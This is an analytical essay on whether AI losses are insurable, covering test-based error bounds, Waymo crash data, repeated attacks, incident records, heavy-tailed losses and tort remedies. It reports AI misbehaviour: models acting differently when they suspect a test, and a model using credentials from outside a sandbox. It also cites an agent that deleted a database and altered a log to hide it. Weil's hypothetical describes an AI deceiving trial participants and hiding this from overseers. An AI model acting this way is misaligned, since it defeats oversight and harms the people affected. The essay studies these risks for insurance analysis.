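Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of machine-learning models since 2018. Its white paper *Insuring Generative AI* describes how it would extend this cover to systems that produce text and images. Munich Re and the developer first agree on a single task and define what counts as a failure. They restrict the topics and format of the input so that a test can cover every kind of input or a representative sample. Munich Re then runs the test to estimate how likely the model is to fall short of an agreed level of performance, and how badly. The premium depends on the result. If the model later falls below the agreed level and damage occurs, Munich Re pays for it.

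In one of the white paper's examples, a developer guarantees that its model will catch at least 99 per cent of fraudulent transactions. Suppose tests put the true detection rate at 99.3 per cent, and a customer has 2,000 fraudulent transactions in a year. The model should miss about 14 of them, and the guarantee fails if it misses more than 20. Bad luck alone would cause that about one year in twenty. For a customer with 10,000 fraudulent transactions a year, the chance of missing the guarantee is well below one in a thousand.

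A policy of this kind is easier to price than ordinary liability insurance because the contract defines failure in numbers. But that definition may not match the policyholder's real exposure. Munich Re points out that a model's user can lose a discrimination lawsuit even if the model does well on the agreed fairness measure. The company says it aims to move from performance cover to full liability cover as the law becomes clearer.

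*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) applied Berliner's nine criteria to errors by software that diagnoses patients. It rated the maximum loss, the average loss and the premium as "quality requirement", meaning that these losses are insurable if tests first show that the system meets a standard. It rated the losses as independent without qualification, which is too generous if hospitals share a model whose error rate is uncertain.

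### When use drifts away from the test

A small drop in performance can greatly increase the insurer's risk. If the fraud model's true detection rate falls from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent, the chance that it misses more than 20 of 2,000 fraudulent transactions rises from about 5 per cent to about 60 per cent. A new kind of transaction or an update to the model could cause such a drop.

Updates are a particular problem for firms that build on another company's foundation model. Munich Re cites research that found a marked decline in GPT-4's performance over time, and notes that firms using such a model often cannot tell when or how its developer changes it. It therefore calls for continuous monitoring and allows the insurer to respond to a decline by pausing the cover or changing the guaranteed level or the fee. These terms keep the insurer's probability estimates valid, but they return part of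 the risk to the policyholder, which has no insurance if its cover is paused after a bad update, when it is most likely to need it.

New kinds of use matter even if the model stays the same. Suppose a share w of real questions is of a kind that the test left out altogether. The test gives no information about them, so in the worst case the model gets them all wrong. The upper bound on the error rate then becomes

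(1−w) × 3/n + w

If one question in a thousand is of a new kind, the upper bound on the error rate after 10,000 perfect answers rises from 3 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000. A longer test of the old kinds of question would barely lower it. Munich Re's restrictions on topic and format keep the share of new kinds of question close to zero. A general office assistant that accepts any request is much harder to restrict, so its tested error rate is less useful to an insurer.

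### Waymo's record

Driverless cars are about as close as AI comes to an ordinary insured risk. American operators must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and they know how far their cars have driven. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 82 per cent fewer. With 182 crashes, chance makes Waymo's rate uncertain by only about 15 per cent either way.

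The result depends on counting the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study by an American road safety institute that insurers fund. Companies had reported 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, but the institute estimated that only 22 per cent were serious enough for a human driver to have reported them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes of that kind in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is large, though smaller than in Waymo's own injury figures, partly because the two studies count different crashes.

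Swiss Re and Waymo also studied liability claims, which matter more to an insurer than crashes. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury (Waymo, 2024). Human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 over the same distance, based on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving in Swiss Re's data, so Waymo's figures were 88 and 92 per cent lower. With only two injury claims, Waymo's true expected number could plausibly be as high as seven, which would still be less than a third of the human figure. Two claims are too few, however, to give a good estimate of what an average injury claim will cost.

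Waymo's crash record has gaps that matter for insurance. Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets because it has driven too few miles on freeways, and it has too few miles in total to compare deaths. The cities covered have little snow. Waymo also combines results from successive versions of its software and hardware, because each version alone has too few crashes. An insurer that covers next year's cars will mostly be insuring versions newer than those in the record.

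On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incursions had occurred in May, and they continued despite an earlier restriction and the company's corrective steps. This was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and Waymo extended it to every market where it offered them. The company said that no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

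The injury rate would have given an insurer no warning of either halt, because the cars had injured nobody and the rate did not cover freeways. The financial loss was also of a different kind, since Waymo lost its freeway income across the whole fleet at once. An insurer could have priced the company's injury liability accurately and still badly misjudged the cost of covering its lost revenue. To price that cover, the insurer would need to know how often a regulator finds a fault serious enough to stop the service, and two halts in one year provide little evidence of that.

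### Attackers who keep trying

The chatbot's 10,000 test questions came from ordinary customers, who ask their questions and leave, whereas an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1−p)^n.

| Attempts | Success rate of 1 in 10,000 | Success rate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
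| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

An average failure rate hides how much the resulting losses differ. Suppose an airline's chatbot has a million conversations a year, of which 10,000 are one criminal's attempts to extract customer records. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the expected number of successes is one per million conversations. That one success could expose every customer's records, whereas a wrong answer about baggage, occurring at the same rate, would cost almost nothing.

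Testing with simulated attacks is of limited help. If a model resists 10,000 of them, the upper bound on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 3 per 10,000 attempts. At that rate, a real attacker making 10,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95 per cent confident of limiting that chance to 1 per cent, the developer would need about 3 million simulated attacks with no successes. Limiting the attacker's attempts is usually cheaper. If the firm blocks an account after 100 suspicious requests, and the attacker cannot simply open another, the chance of success in the first column falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

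Munich Re proposes simulating many attacks on a model's private data, including prompt injections, and using the success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. The insurer also needs to know how many attacks there will be. If criminals attack twice as often as expected, claims will be about twice as frequent as estimated, even if the success rate was measured correctly. The simulated attacks also have to resemble those that criminals will use, and criminals have an incentive to invent different ones.

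Real attempts are not independent either. An attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. But some attacks that fail once will fail every time. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to any one attack, but it shows why a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against someone with time and an automated tool.

Past claims are also a poor guide because the frequency of future claims depends partly on whom criminals decide to attack and how. Criminals may even prefer victims with insurance. Suppose a gang attacks firms that still approve large payments after a video call. A firm that requires a second signature may go for years without a claim. If the other firms then adopt the same rule, the gang will look for a way around it, and the first firm may suffer a loss even though its own precautions have not changed.

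### Models that recognise a test

A misaligned model might deliberately behave better in tests than in use, which there is no reason to expect with accidents. If it avoids forbidden actions whenever it detects a test, its good results don't show how it will behave in use.

Suppose such a model recognises a share d of n tests. Only the other n(1−d) tests are informative, and if it breaks no rules in any of them, the 95 per cent upper bound is

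3 / (n × (1−d))

If an AI model passes all 10,000 tests but recognises 96 per cent of them as tests, only the other 400 are evidence of how it behaves in real work. The 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 75 in 10,000, even if those 400 tests are a fair sample of real work. If it recognises all 10,000, the tests give no bound.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model might have behaved just as well without the suspicion. It may also suspect a test during real work, and behave well there for the same reason. But an insurer has no simple way to tell how much of the good behaviour depends on the suspicion.

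Anthropic's own tests do not give the probability of an insurance claim. According to a November 2026 report by Help Net Security, a trade publication, the company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. Ordinary work seldom offers a model such an easy way out, and using a file from outside need not cost anybody money.

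The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is encouraging, but shows how quickly a measured rate can go out of date. An insurer that had set a premium from tests of Mythos 5 would have overestimated the rate for its successor about twelvefold, and the next change could be an increase. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement might therefore be confined to tests.

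In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

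An insurer needs a number to set a premium, and METR's description of the risk as "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. METR's main reason for calling the risk low is also temporary. A one-year policy may cover models that did not exist when it began, and the reason will be weaker if those models are more capable.

Records of real use avoid some of the problems of testing. If a firm monitors n tasks and detects no forbidden actions, and its monitoring would have caught a share c of them, the upper bound on their rate is 3/(c × n). With a million tasks and monitoring that catches half of all violations, the bound would be 6 in a million, whether or not the model suspected a test. But c is hard to measure. The logistics firm's agent altered the activity log to hide its deletion, so a firm that relied on that log would have counted the task as a success.

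### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

Researchers have developed methods to estimate the probability of behaviour that would almost never appear in an ordinary test. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several on small models with up to four layers in their 2024 paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular unlikely word, when the true probability was between about one in a billion and one in 100,000.

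One group of methods uses importance sampling, in which the tester chooses inputs that are likely to cause the behaviour and then corrects for that choice. Suppose a phrase appears in one request in 10 million, and a model makes a costly error in 20 per cent of the requests that contain it. The tester puts the phrase in half of 2,000 test requests and sees about 200 errors, a rate of 10 per cent. Since the phrase is 5 million times as common in the test as in real use, the tester divides that rate by 5 million to get a real-use error rate of one in 50 million. Random testing would need about 150 million requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such error.

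The other group of methods estimates the probability without finding an input that causes the behaviour. The tester records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it and calculates how often the activity would reach a range that produces the behaviour. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, both groups of methods did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. The methods that fit a distribution may still be more useful against misalignment, because a tester might never find the situation in which the model would break its instructions. But their estimates depend on the fitted distribution being right in a range that the tester has not observed.

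In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would respond to each test query with a given harmful behaviour. Most of these chances were tiny, but the highest grew as the number of queries increased. If q is the highest chance among n queries, −ln q falls by roughly the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the one most likely to produce the behaviour does so once in 22,000 responses. If q is the probability of the behaviour per response, −ln q is 10. Among 10,000 queries, the worst produces it once in 3,000 responses, so −ln q is 8. If −ln q keeps falling by a fifth for every tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be about 4.1 for 10 million queries, and the worst will produce the behaviour about once in 60 responses. The tester can make this forecast without seeing any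 harmful responses in an ordinary test. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

Each method replaces a large number of trials with an assumption, and the assumptions suit some kinds of loss better than others.

| Method | Main assumption | Accidents | Misuse | Misalignment |
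|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Later inputs resemble the test inputs | Reasonable for a narrow task and a stable model | Fails when attackers choose the inputs | Holds only if the model acts alike in tests and use |
| Importance sampling | The tester knows how common each input is | Reasonable where the firm keeps good records of use | Finds weaknesses, but not how often attackers will use them | May miss the situation that matters |
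| Fitting internal activity | The fitted pattern holds beyond the observed range | Plausible, but shown only in small models | Fails if attackers push the model outside that range | Useful in principle, since the tester need not see the behaviour |
| Forecasting from the worst queries | The trend continues, and later queries come from the same source | Reasonable while use is stable | Fails when attackers find a new technique | Fails if the model acts differently in tests |

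The forecasting method is probably the most practical for an accident insurer, because it deals with the large gap between the number of queries in a test and in a year of use. None of the methods gives a cost, so the insurer would still have to estimate how often the behaviour leads to a claim.

### What incident records can supply

Insurers without claims data can look at public reports of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 related reports in the crowdsourced AI Incident Database as of October 2025. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined that database with two others to get 1,901 incidents. Leung and colleagues used 3,054 incidents from 2024 to 2026 in *Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion to their paper on the insurability of AI.

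Their companion study found little relation between the losses that insurers advertise cover for and the incidents that occur. Seven products in their survey cover model drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as real-world conditions change from those in its training data, but the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, which was the most common type of incident in recent data.

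The zero for model drift should not reassure insurers much. A fake video call that costs a company millions makes the news, but a model that slowly gets worse at spotting defective car parts does not, and its owner has no reason to publicise the problem. The study's comparison is therefore better evidence about which losses become public than about which products insurers have priced wrongly.

The records also define harm broadly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the AI Incident Database's definition, which includes an "alleged harm or near harm event", but an insurer does not pay for a near miss. Many real losses also never reach a database, and the paper describes the counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm because under-reporting is so common. Sorting the incidents by cause also takes care. In one case in *Whose Risks Count?*,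 the database lists hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they exploited, so an insurer using this label to identify potential policyholders would wrongly include the hackers.

Past frequency is least useful for predicting deliberate incidents, because the people who cause them change their methods. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 51 per cent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database as intentionally caused, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos.

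An insurer needs to know the number of AI incidents per use, but for most kinds of AI nobody publishes the amount of use. A rise in the number of incidents alone does not show that AI is becoming riskier to insure. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) reports a finding by the broker WTW that AI incidents rose by about 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. If use doubled each year over that period, incidents per use fell by about a quarter each year.

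*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to make up for missing data on how much AI systems are used. For driverless cars it uses the miles that companies report to California. For deepfakes it estimates the number of users from how many people have marked the main open-source programs as favourites on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The mileage is close to what a motor insurer would use, but the GitHub count is a much weaker measure, because someone who marks a program may never run it or may use it to defraud hundreds of people. The paper also adjusts for reporting delays of days to months and for changes in public attention, either of which can look like a change in risk.

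Some researchers have used records of other cyber incidents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way of pricing losses from AI agents and checks its list of the ways a loss can happen against a public collection of 10,037 incidents. All but one fitted at least one category on the list. The paper says this supports the list, but not any estimate of how often AI agents will cause losses.

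Lawsuits provide figures for the size of losses, but slowly and incompletely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that many cases settle out of court and others take months or years to finish. The largest awards are also the most likely to become public, so an average of public awards would be too high. EconoFact lists the lack of reliable incident data among the reasons insurers are not confident about covering large AI losses.

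Only insurers' own claims data would show how often policies pay out and how much. Leung and colleagues found no AI insurance product with a published loss development triangle. This table shows how the claims from each year's policies grow as late claims arrive and lawsuits end. Two specialist sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had been selling AI cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re has a longer record but does not publish the losses from its AI business.

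Even shared claims data would take a long time to become useful. To estimate a claim rate to within 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, an insurer needs about 1,080 independent claims. At one claim per hundred policies a year, that requires about 108,000 policy-years of cover. An insurer with 5,000 policies would need more than 20 years to collect that many claims, and its policyholders would have replaced their models many times by then.

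## How large can an AI loss be, and does a policy limit solve the problem?

Insurers need to know how much a claim could cost, as well as how often policyholders will claim. They usually deal with very large losses by setting a policy limit, the most they will pay under one policy. A limit makes a single policy much easier to price, but it protects the insurer less when many policyholders claim at once, and it does not reduce the harm itself.

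### Three measures of the same loss

Suppose a faulty diagnostic model misses tumours at 200 hospitals, and the harm to patients is a $3 billion loss to society. Some patients never learn of the error and others cannot prove it, so the hospitals owe only $2 billion, a loss of $10 million each before insurance. One insurer has 150 of these hospitals as policyholders, each with a policy limit of $5 million, so it loses 150 × $5 million, or $750 million, across its portfolio.

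The limit halves what the insurer pays, but the hospitals still owe the other half. If they cannot pay it, the patients are not fully compensated. Parametrix attributed the small insured share of the CrowdStrike losses to low policy limits and to the fact that large companies bear much of each loss themselves before their insurance pays.

The insurability condition concerns the insurer's loss. If one event could trigger claims on n policies, each with a limit of L, the insurer could lose up to n × L. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies with a $10 million limit has promised up to $10 billion. If it has $500 million available, it can pay 50 claims in full. If losses are independent and each policy has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim each year, the insurer can expect ten claims a year and will practically never face more than 50. But a shared model fault that caused full claims from 6 per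 cent of its policyholders would bankrupt it.

The insurer could cut the limit to $500,000 and still pay if all 1,000 policyholders claimed. But a firm with a $10 million loss would then recover only a twentieth of it, and might reasonably decide that the policy wasn't worth buying.

### Heavy tails

How much a limit leaves uncovered depends on how much of the expected cost comes from rare, very large losses. When they make up a large part of it, the losses have a heavy tail. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

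(m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss and α is an exponent that determines how quickly large losses become rare. With a minimum of $1 million and an exponent of 1.2, about 6 per cent of losses exceed $10 million and 0.4 per cent exceed $100 million. The mean loss is αm/(α−1), or $6 million, and the share of the expected loss above a policy limit L is

(m/L)^(α−1) / α

Fewer than one loss in 100 exceeds a $50 million limit, but the amount above the limit makes up about 38 per cent of the expected loss. The table shows how strongly this share depends on the exponent.

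| Exponent | Mean loss | Losses above $50m | Share of expected loss above $50m | Mean payment with a $50m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5m | 1 in 125,000 | 0.01% | $1.5m |
| 2 | $2m | 1 in 2,500 | 1% | $2.0m |
| 1.5 | $3m | 1 in 354 | 9% | $2.7m |
| 1.2 | $6m | 1 in 109 | 38% | $3.7m |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 in 50 | Infinite amount | $4.9m |

Raising the limit reduces the uncovered share of the expected loss only slowly. At an exponent of 1.2, a $1 billion limit would leave 21 per cent uncovered, and reducing that to 10 per cent would take a limit of about $40 billion.

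If the tail exponent is 1 or below, losses ten times as large are at most ten times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size then adds at least as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the expected loss is infinite and no premium is high enough for unlimited cover.

Real losses cannot exceed everything people own, so their true mean is finite, but it may depend heavily on the ceiling. With an exponent of 0.8, the mean is about $59 million if the ceiling is $1 trillion and about $155 million if it is $100 trillion. An insurer has no claims near either ceiling to help it choose one.

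Insurers still set limits because a limit makes a wrong estimate of the exponent less damaging, as the last column of the table shows. If an insurer believes the exponent is 1.2 and it is really 1, the expected cost of an unlimited claim is infinite instead of $6 million. With a $50 million limit, the expected cost is $4.9 million instead of $3.7 million, an error that a generous safety margin could absorb.

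The exponent of 1.2 is illustrative, because insurers have published too little claims data to estimate the real figure for AI. Early claims would probably make the tail look lighter than it is. In a sample of 100 losses with that exponent, there is about an even chance that none exceeds $63 million, although losses above that size account for 44 per cent of the expected cost.

### When pooling stops helping

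Heavy tails also weaken the benefit of holding many policies. Suppose n insurers share n independent Pareto losses equally. An insurer's share of one loss exceeds x only if that loss exceeds nx. Any of the n losses could be the one that does, so the chance that an insurer's total exceeds a very large amount x is roughly

n × (m/(nx))^α = n^(1−α) × (m/x)^α

Pooling therefore multiplies the chance of a very bad result by n^(1−α). With 100 risks and an exponent α of 2, that chance falls by 99 per cent. At 1.2 it falls by 60 per cent, and at 1 it does not change. At 0.8 it becomes 2.5 times as high, so each insurer would be safer with one whole risk than with a hundredth of each of 100 risks.

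Policy limits cap each loss, so pooling becomes useful again if the pool is large enough. But insurers may never form such a pool. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) presents a model in which losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, so an insurer's owners can lose no more than the capital they put in. Under these conditions, insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or share them through reinsurance, even though the market has enough capacity to spread the risk fully.

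In a simplified example that ignores premiums, twenty insurers have $1.2 billion each, and each considers covering a different catastrophe that has a 1 per cent yearly chance of costing $10 billion.

- If each insurer covers one catastrophe alone, it has a 1 per cent chance of ruin each year.
- If five insurers share five catastrophes, each event costs every member $2 billion. Any one event ruins them all, and the yearly chance of ruin is 4.9 per cent.
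- If all 20 share 20 catastrophes, each event costs every member $500 million. They can pay for two in a year, and the chance of three or more is about 0.1 per cent.

A small pool is worse for its members than no pool, because an insurer that fails alone loses only its $1.2 billion and leaves the other $8.8 billion unpaid. Sharing the loss therefore mostly benefits the claimants. Ibragimov and colleagues see a possible role for a central agency that brings insurers together.

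An AI pool would struggle to reach the safe size, because the example needs 20 independent catastrophe risks and only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. Trout, who works for the specialist seller AIUC, nonetheless favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major developers against catastrophe. His case rests mainly on the insurer's ability to make developers more careful, which could be worth having even if the pool spread the risk badly.

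### How large each kind of loss can become

The way a firm uses an AI system usually limits the loss from each accidental error. A chatbot that misquotes a fare can cost the airline roughly the price of a ticket. But a model can repeat an error many times before anybody notices. If a lender's model wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants and each has a claim worth $5,000, the lender owes $500 million.

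How the loss is split then depends on the policy's limits. With a limit of $1 million per claim and no limit for the year, the lender's insurer would owe the full $500 million. With a yearly limit of $5 million, the lender would bear $495 million. Jia and colleagues give the example of a health-care AI that makes diagnoses or plans treatments, which could malfunction and harm enough people to overwhelm insurers. Most accidents are far smaller, and a yearly limit deals with them well if the insurer also tracks how many of its policyholders use the same model.

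The ordinary use of an AI system doesn't limit the size of a misuse loss, because criminals choose their targets for what they can get. In the Arup case, S&P Global describes a video call in which an employee was deceived into believing he was speaking to the chief financial officer. The loss was limited only by how much he could transfer. An attack on a power grid could cost far more, and most of the people it harmed would have no connection with the attacker, the developer or any deployer.

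Anthropic discusses such attacks in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before going public. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company lists malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure as possible misuses of its models, and says that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds a warning that the most capable models could help people pursue dangerous weapons if safeguards fail. An epidemic started this way would also bring claims to life and health insurers that had never sold AI coverage.

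Misalignment losses may have the widest range. The logistics firm's deleted database is at the low end. The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access, which may be much more than its task requires. Anthropic warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

A small misalignment could also grow before anyone filed a claim. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour in that work could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models, and every firm that later used those models would be exposed to the same fault.

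The largest potential losses come from what Anthropic calls "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. An insurer could not set a premium for this loss even if it knew the exact probability, since nobody would be left to claim or to pay.

Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against investor lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely the dangers are. But a company selling shares also wants to look like a sound investment, which gives it a reason to understate the dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played the danger down considerably.

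### The cover developers and deployers can buy

Even the moderate end of this range exceeds the available cover. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. In the Pareto example with an exponent of 1.2, a $25 million limit would leave 44 per cent of the expected loss uncovered, and a $50 million limit would leave 38 per cent.

The largest reported cover for a developer is OpenAI's. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025), a *Financial Times* story, reports that the company has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged with help from the broker Aon. The figure comes from unnamed people familiar with the policy. According to Insurance Journal's (2025) summary of the story, another person said the amount was significantly lower, but all agreed that it fell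 far short of the potential losses from multibillion-dollar lawsuits. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relies on the same story, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is five times that amount. It covers roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each, so many modest losses added up to a very large one. CSIS says Anthropic agreed to pay from its balance sheet. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports only that insurance did not fully pay for it, so insurers may have paid part.

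Sellers also found that Anthropic has given customers uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse certain losses with no maximum. A developer that makes such a promise and buys insurance with a limit must cover any losses above that limit itself. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It doubts that any single insurer has the capacity to cover a catastrophe, and thinks even the whole insurance industry might not.

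That doubt is reasonable. Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers had about $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024. They hold this money against hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they cover, so they could commit only a small part of it to AI. One per cent would be about $7 billion, enough to pay only four settlements the size of Anthropic's.

| | Amount | Multiple of a $50m limit |
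|---|---|---|
| Highest specialist AI limit | $50 million | 1 |
| OpenAI's reported cover (disputed) | $300 million | 6 |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 30 |
| Anthropic's funds, October 2026 | $131 billion | 2,620 |
| Capital of the world's reinsurers, end of 2024 | $715 billion | 14,300 |

Anthropic's funds, according to the prospectus figures Mowshowitz cites, are far larger than the limit of any AI policy. For a loss of several billion dollars, claimants would depend almost entirely on Anthropic's money. Anthropic may not keep that money for long, because its commitments to buy computing power total roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count, about six times what it has on hand.

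### Harm too large for any award of damages

A court can make a developer compensate its victims only while the developer has money and the courts still function. A company with $100 billion would be bankrupted by causing either $200 billion or $2 trillion of harm, so the threat of paying compensation gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, AI harm has a very heavy tail, but his claim is a judgment about future systems, since there are no past losses of this kind.

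Weil's remedy is to make developers pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants and causes each of them $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total.

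The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each participant $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, on top of the $100,000.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil describes the aim as making developers and deployers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The $2 billion award achieves this only if such a deployment always leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, the expected payment would be $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to achieve the aim. The less often these deployments lead to successful lawsuits, the larger the award must be, until the developer cannot pay that either.

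Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, cannot deal adequately with very large harms. He accepts that this is true of current American law. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which claimants could seldom prove in AI cases, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation (200 times in his example). But he argues that state courts have the power to change these rules, and that legislatures could too.

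A harder objection is that no jury can tell whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2 per cent or 0.002 per cent, and the award would differ a hundredfold. Weil answers that regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and must do so before the system has failed, whereas a jury would at least know how it failed. This is a fair argument for courts over regulators, but it does little to help an insurer, which also has to set its premium before the failure.

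The proposal also depends on small failures coming before large ones. If developers expect few small failures, they have little to fear from punitive damages. They might also prevent the small failures without removing the danger, for instance by training a model not to deceive trial participants when it would still deceive people if more were at stake. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could be a problem. He would base the award largely on how far precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe, so that a developer gains little by preventing only the smaller harm. He thinks neither problem is likely, but concedes that either might call for other policies.

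Weil also suggests that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance, and to carry more of it if their models have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy enough insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model. Because specialist policies have limits of $50 million, a developer required to cover the $2 billion award in his example would have to find almost all of the money itself.

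## Are AI losses accidental, and does insurance make anyone less careful?

A developer that must pay most of a large damages award itself has a strong reason to prevent the harm, and insurance weakens that reason. Insurers respond by excluding losses the policyholder causes on purpose and by writing policies so that carelessness still costs the policyholder money. Both are harder with AI, because a system can do harm its owner never chose and an insurer can rarely see how carefully the owner runs it.

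### Chance from the policyholder's side

Whether a loss counts as accidental (the fortuity condition) depends on who holds the policy. A car theft is deliberate for the thief but accidental for the owner, so only the owner can insure against it.

Accident losses easily meet this condition. Air Canada, for example, did not want its chatbot to misstate the rules on bereavement fares. The loss would still count as accidental even if the airline had been careless, since liability insurance exists largely to cover the results of carelessness.

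A loss from misuse can be accidental for the victim even though the perpetrator caused it deliberately. Arup was in the car owner's position, and so is a deployer whose chatbot reveals customer records to a criminal, even though its own system did the damage. Trout concludes that insurance can make policyholders more careful about accidents but cannot restrain people who do harm deliberately.

The old exclusion for intentional acts also applies to companies that deceive others about AI. Leung and colleagues treat AI-washing, in which a company exaggerates its use of AI, as an ordinary case of this exclusion.

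A loss is still a matter of chance when its probability is known. Life insurers, for example, know death rates very well. But a loss can become so frequent that it is an ordinary expense. Suppose an AI error costs $1,000 and occurs once in 10,000 tasks. A firm that runs a million tasks a year should expect about 100 errors costing $100,000 in total, give or take 10 per cent. An insurer would have to charge at least that much plus its own expenses, so the firm is better off budgeting for the errors itself.

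Now suppose the error costs $1 million and occurs once in 10 million tasks. The expected cost is still $100,000 a year, but the firm has only about a 10 per cent chance of a loss in a given year. This risk is worth insuring even if the developer has measured the error rate exactly.

### An agent compared with a dishonest employee

A misaligned agent is separate from the policyholder, but unlike a car thief, it works for the policyholder and uses access the policyholder gave it. The closest familiar case is a dishonest employee. Employers have long insured against theft by their own staff, because such theft is accidental from the employer's point of view even though the employee intends it.

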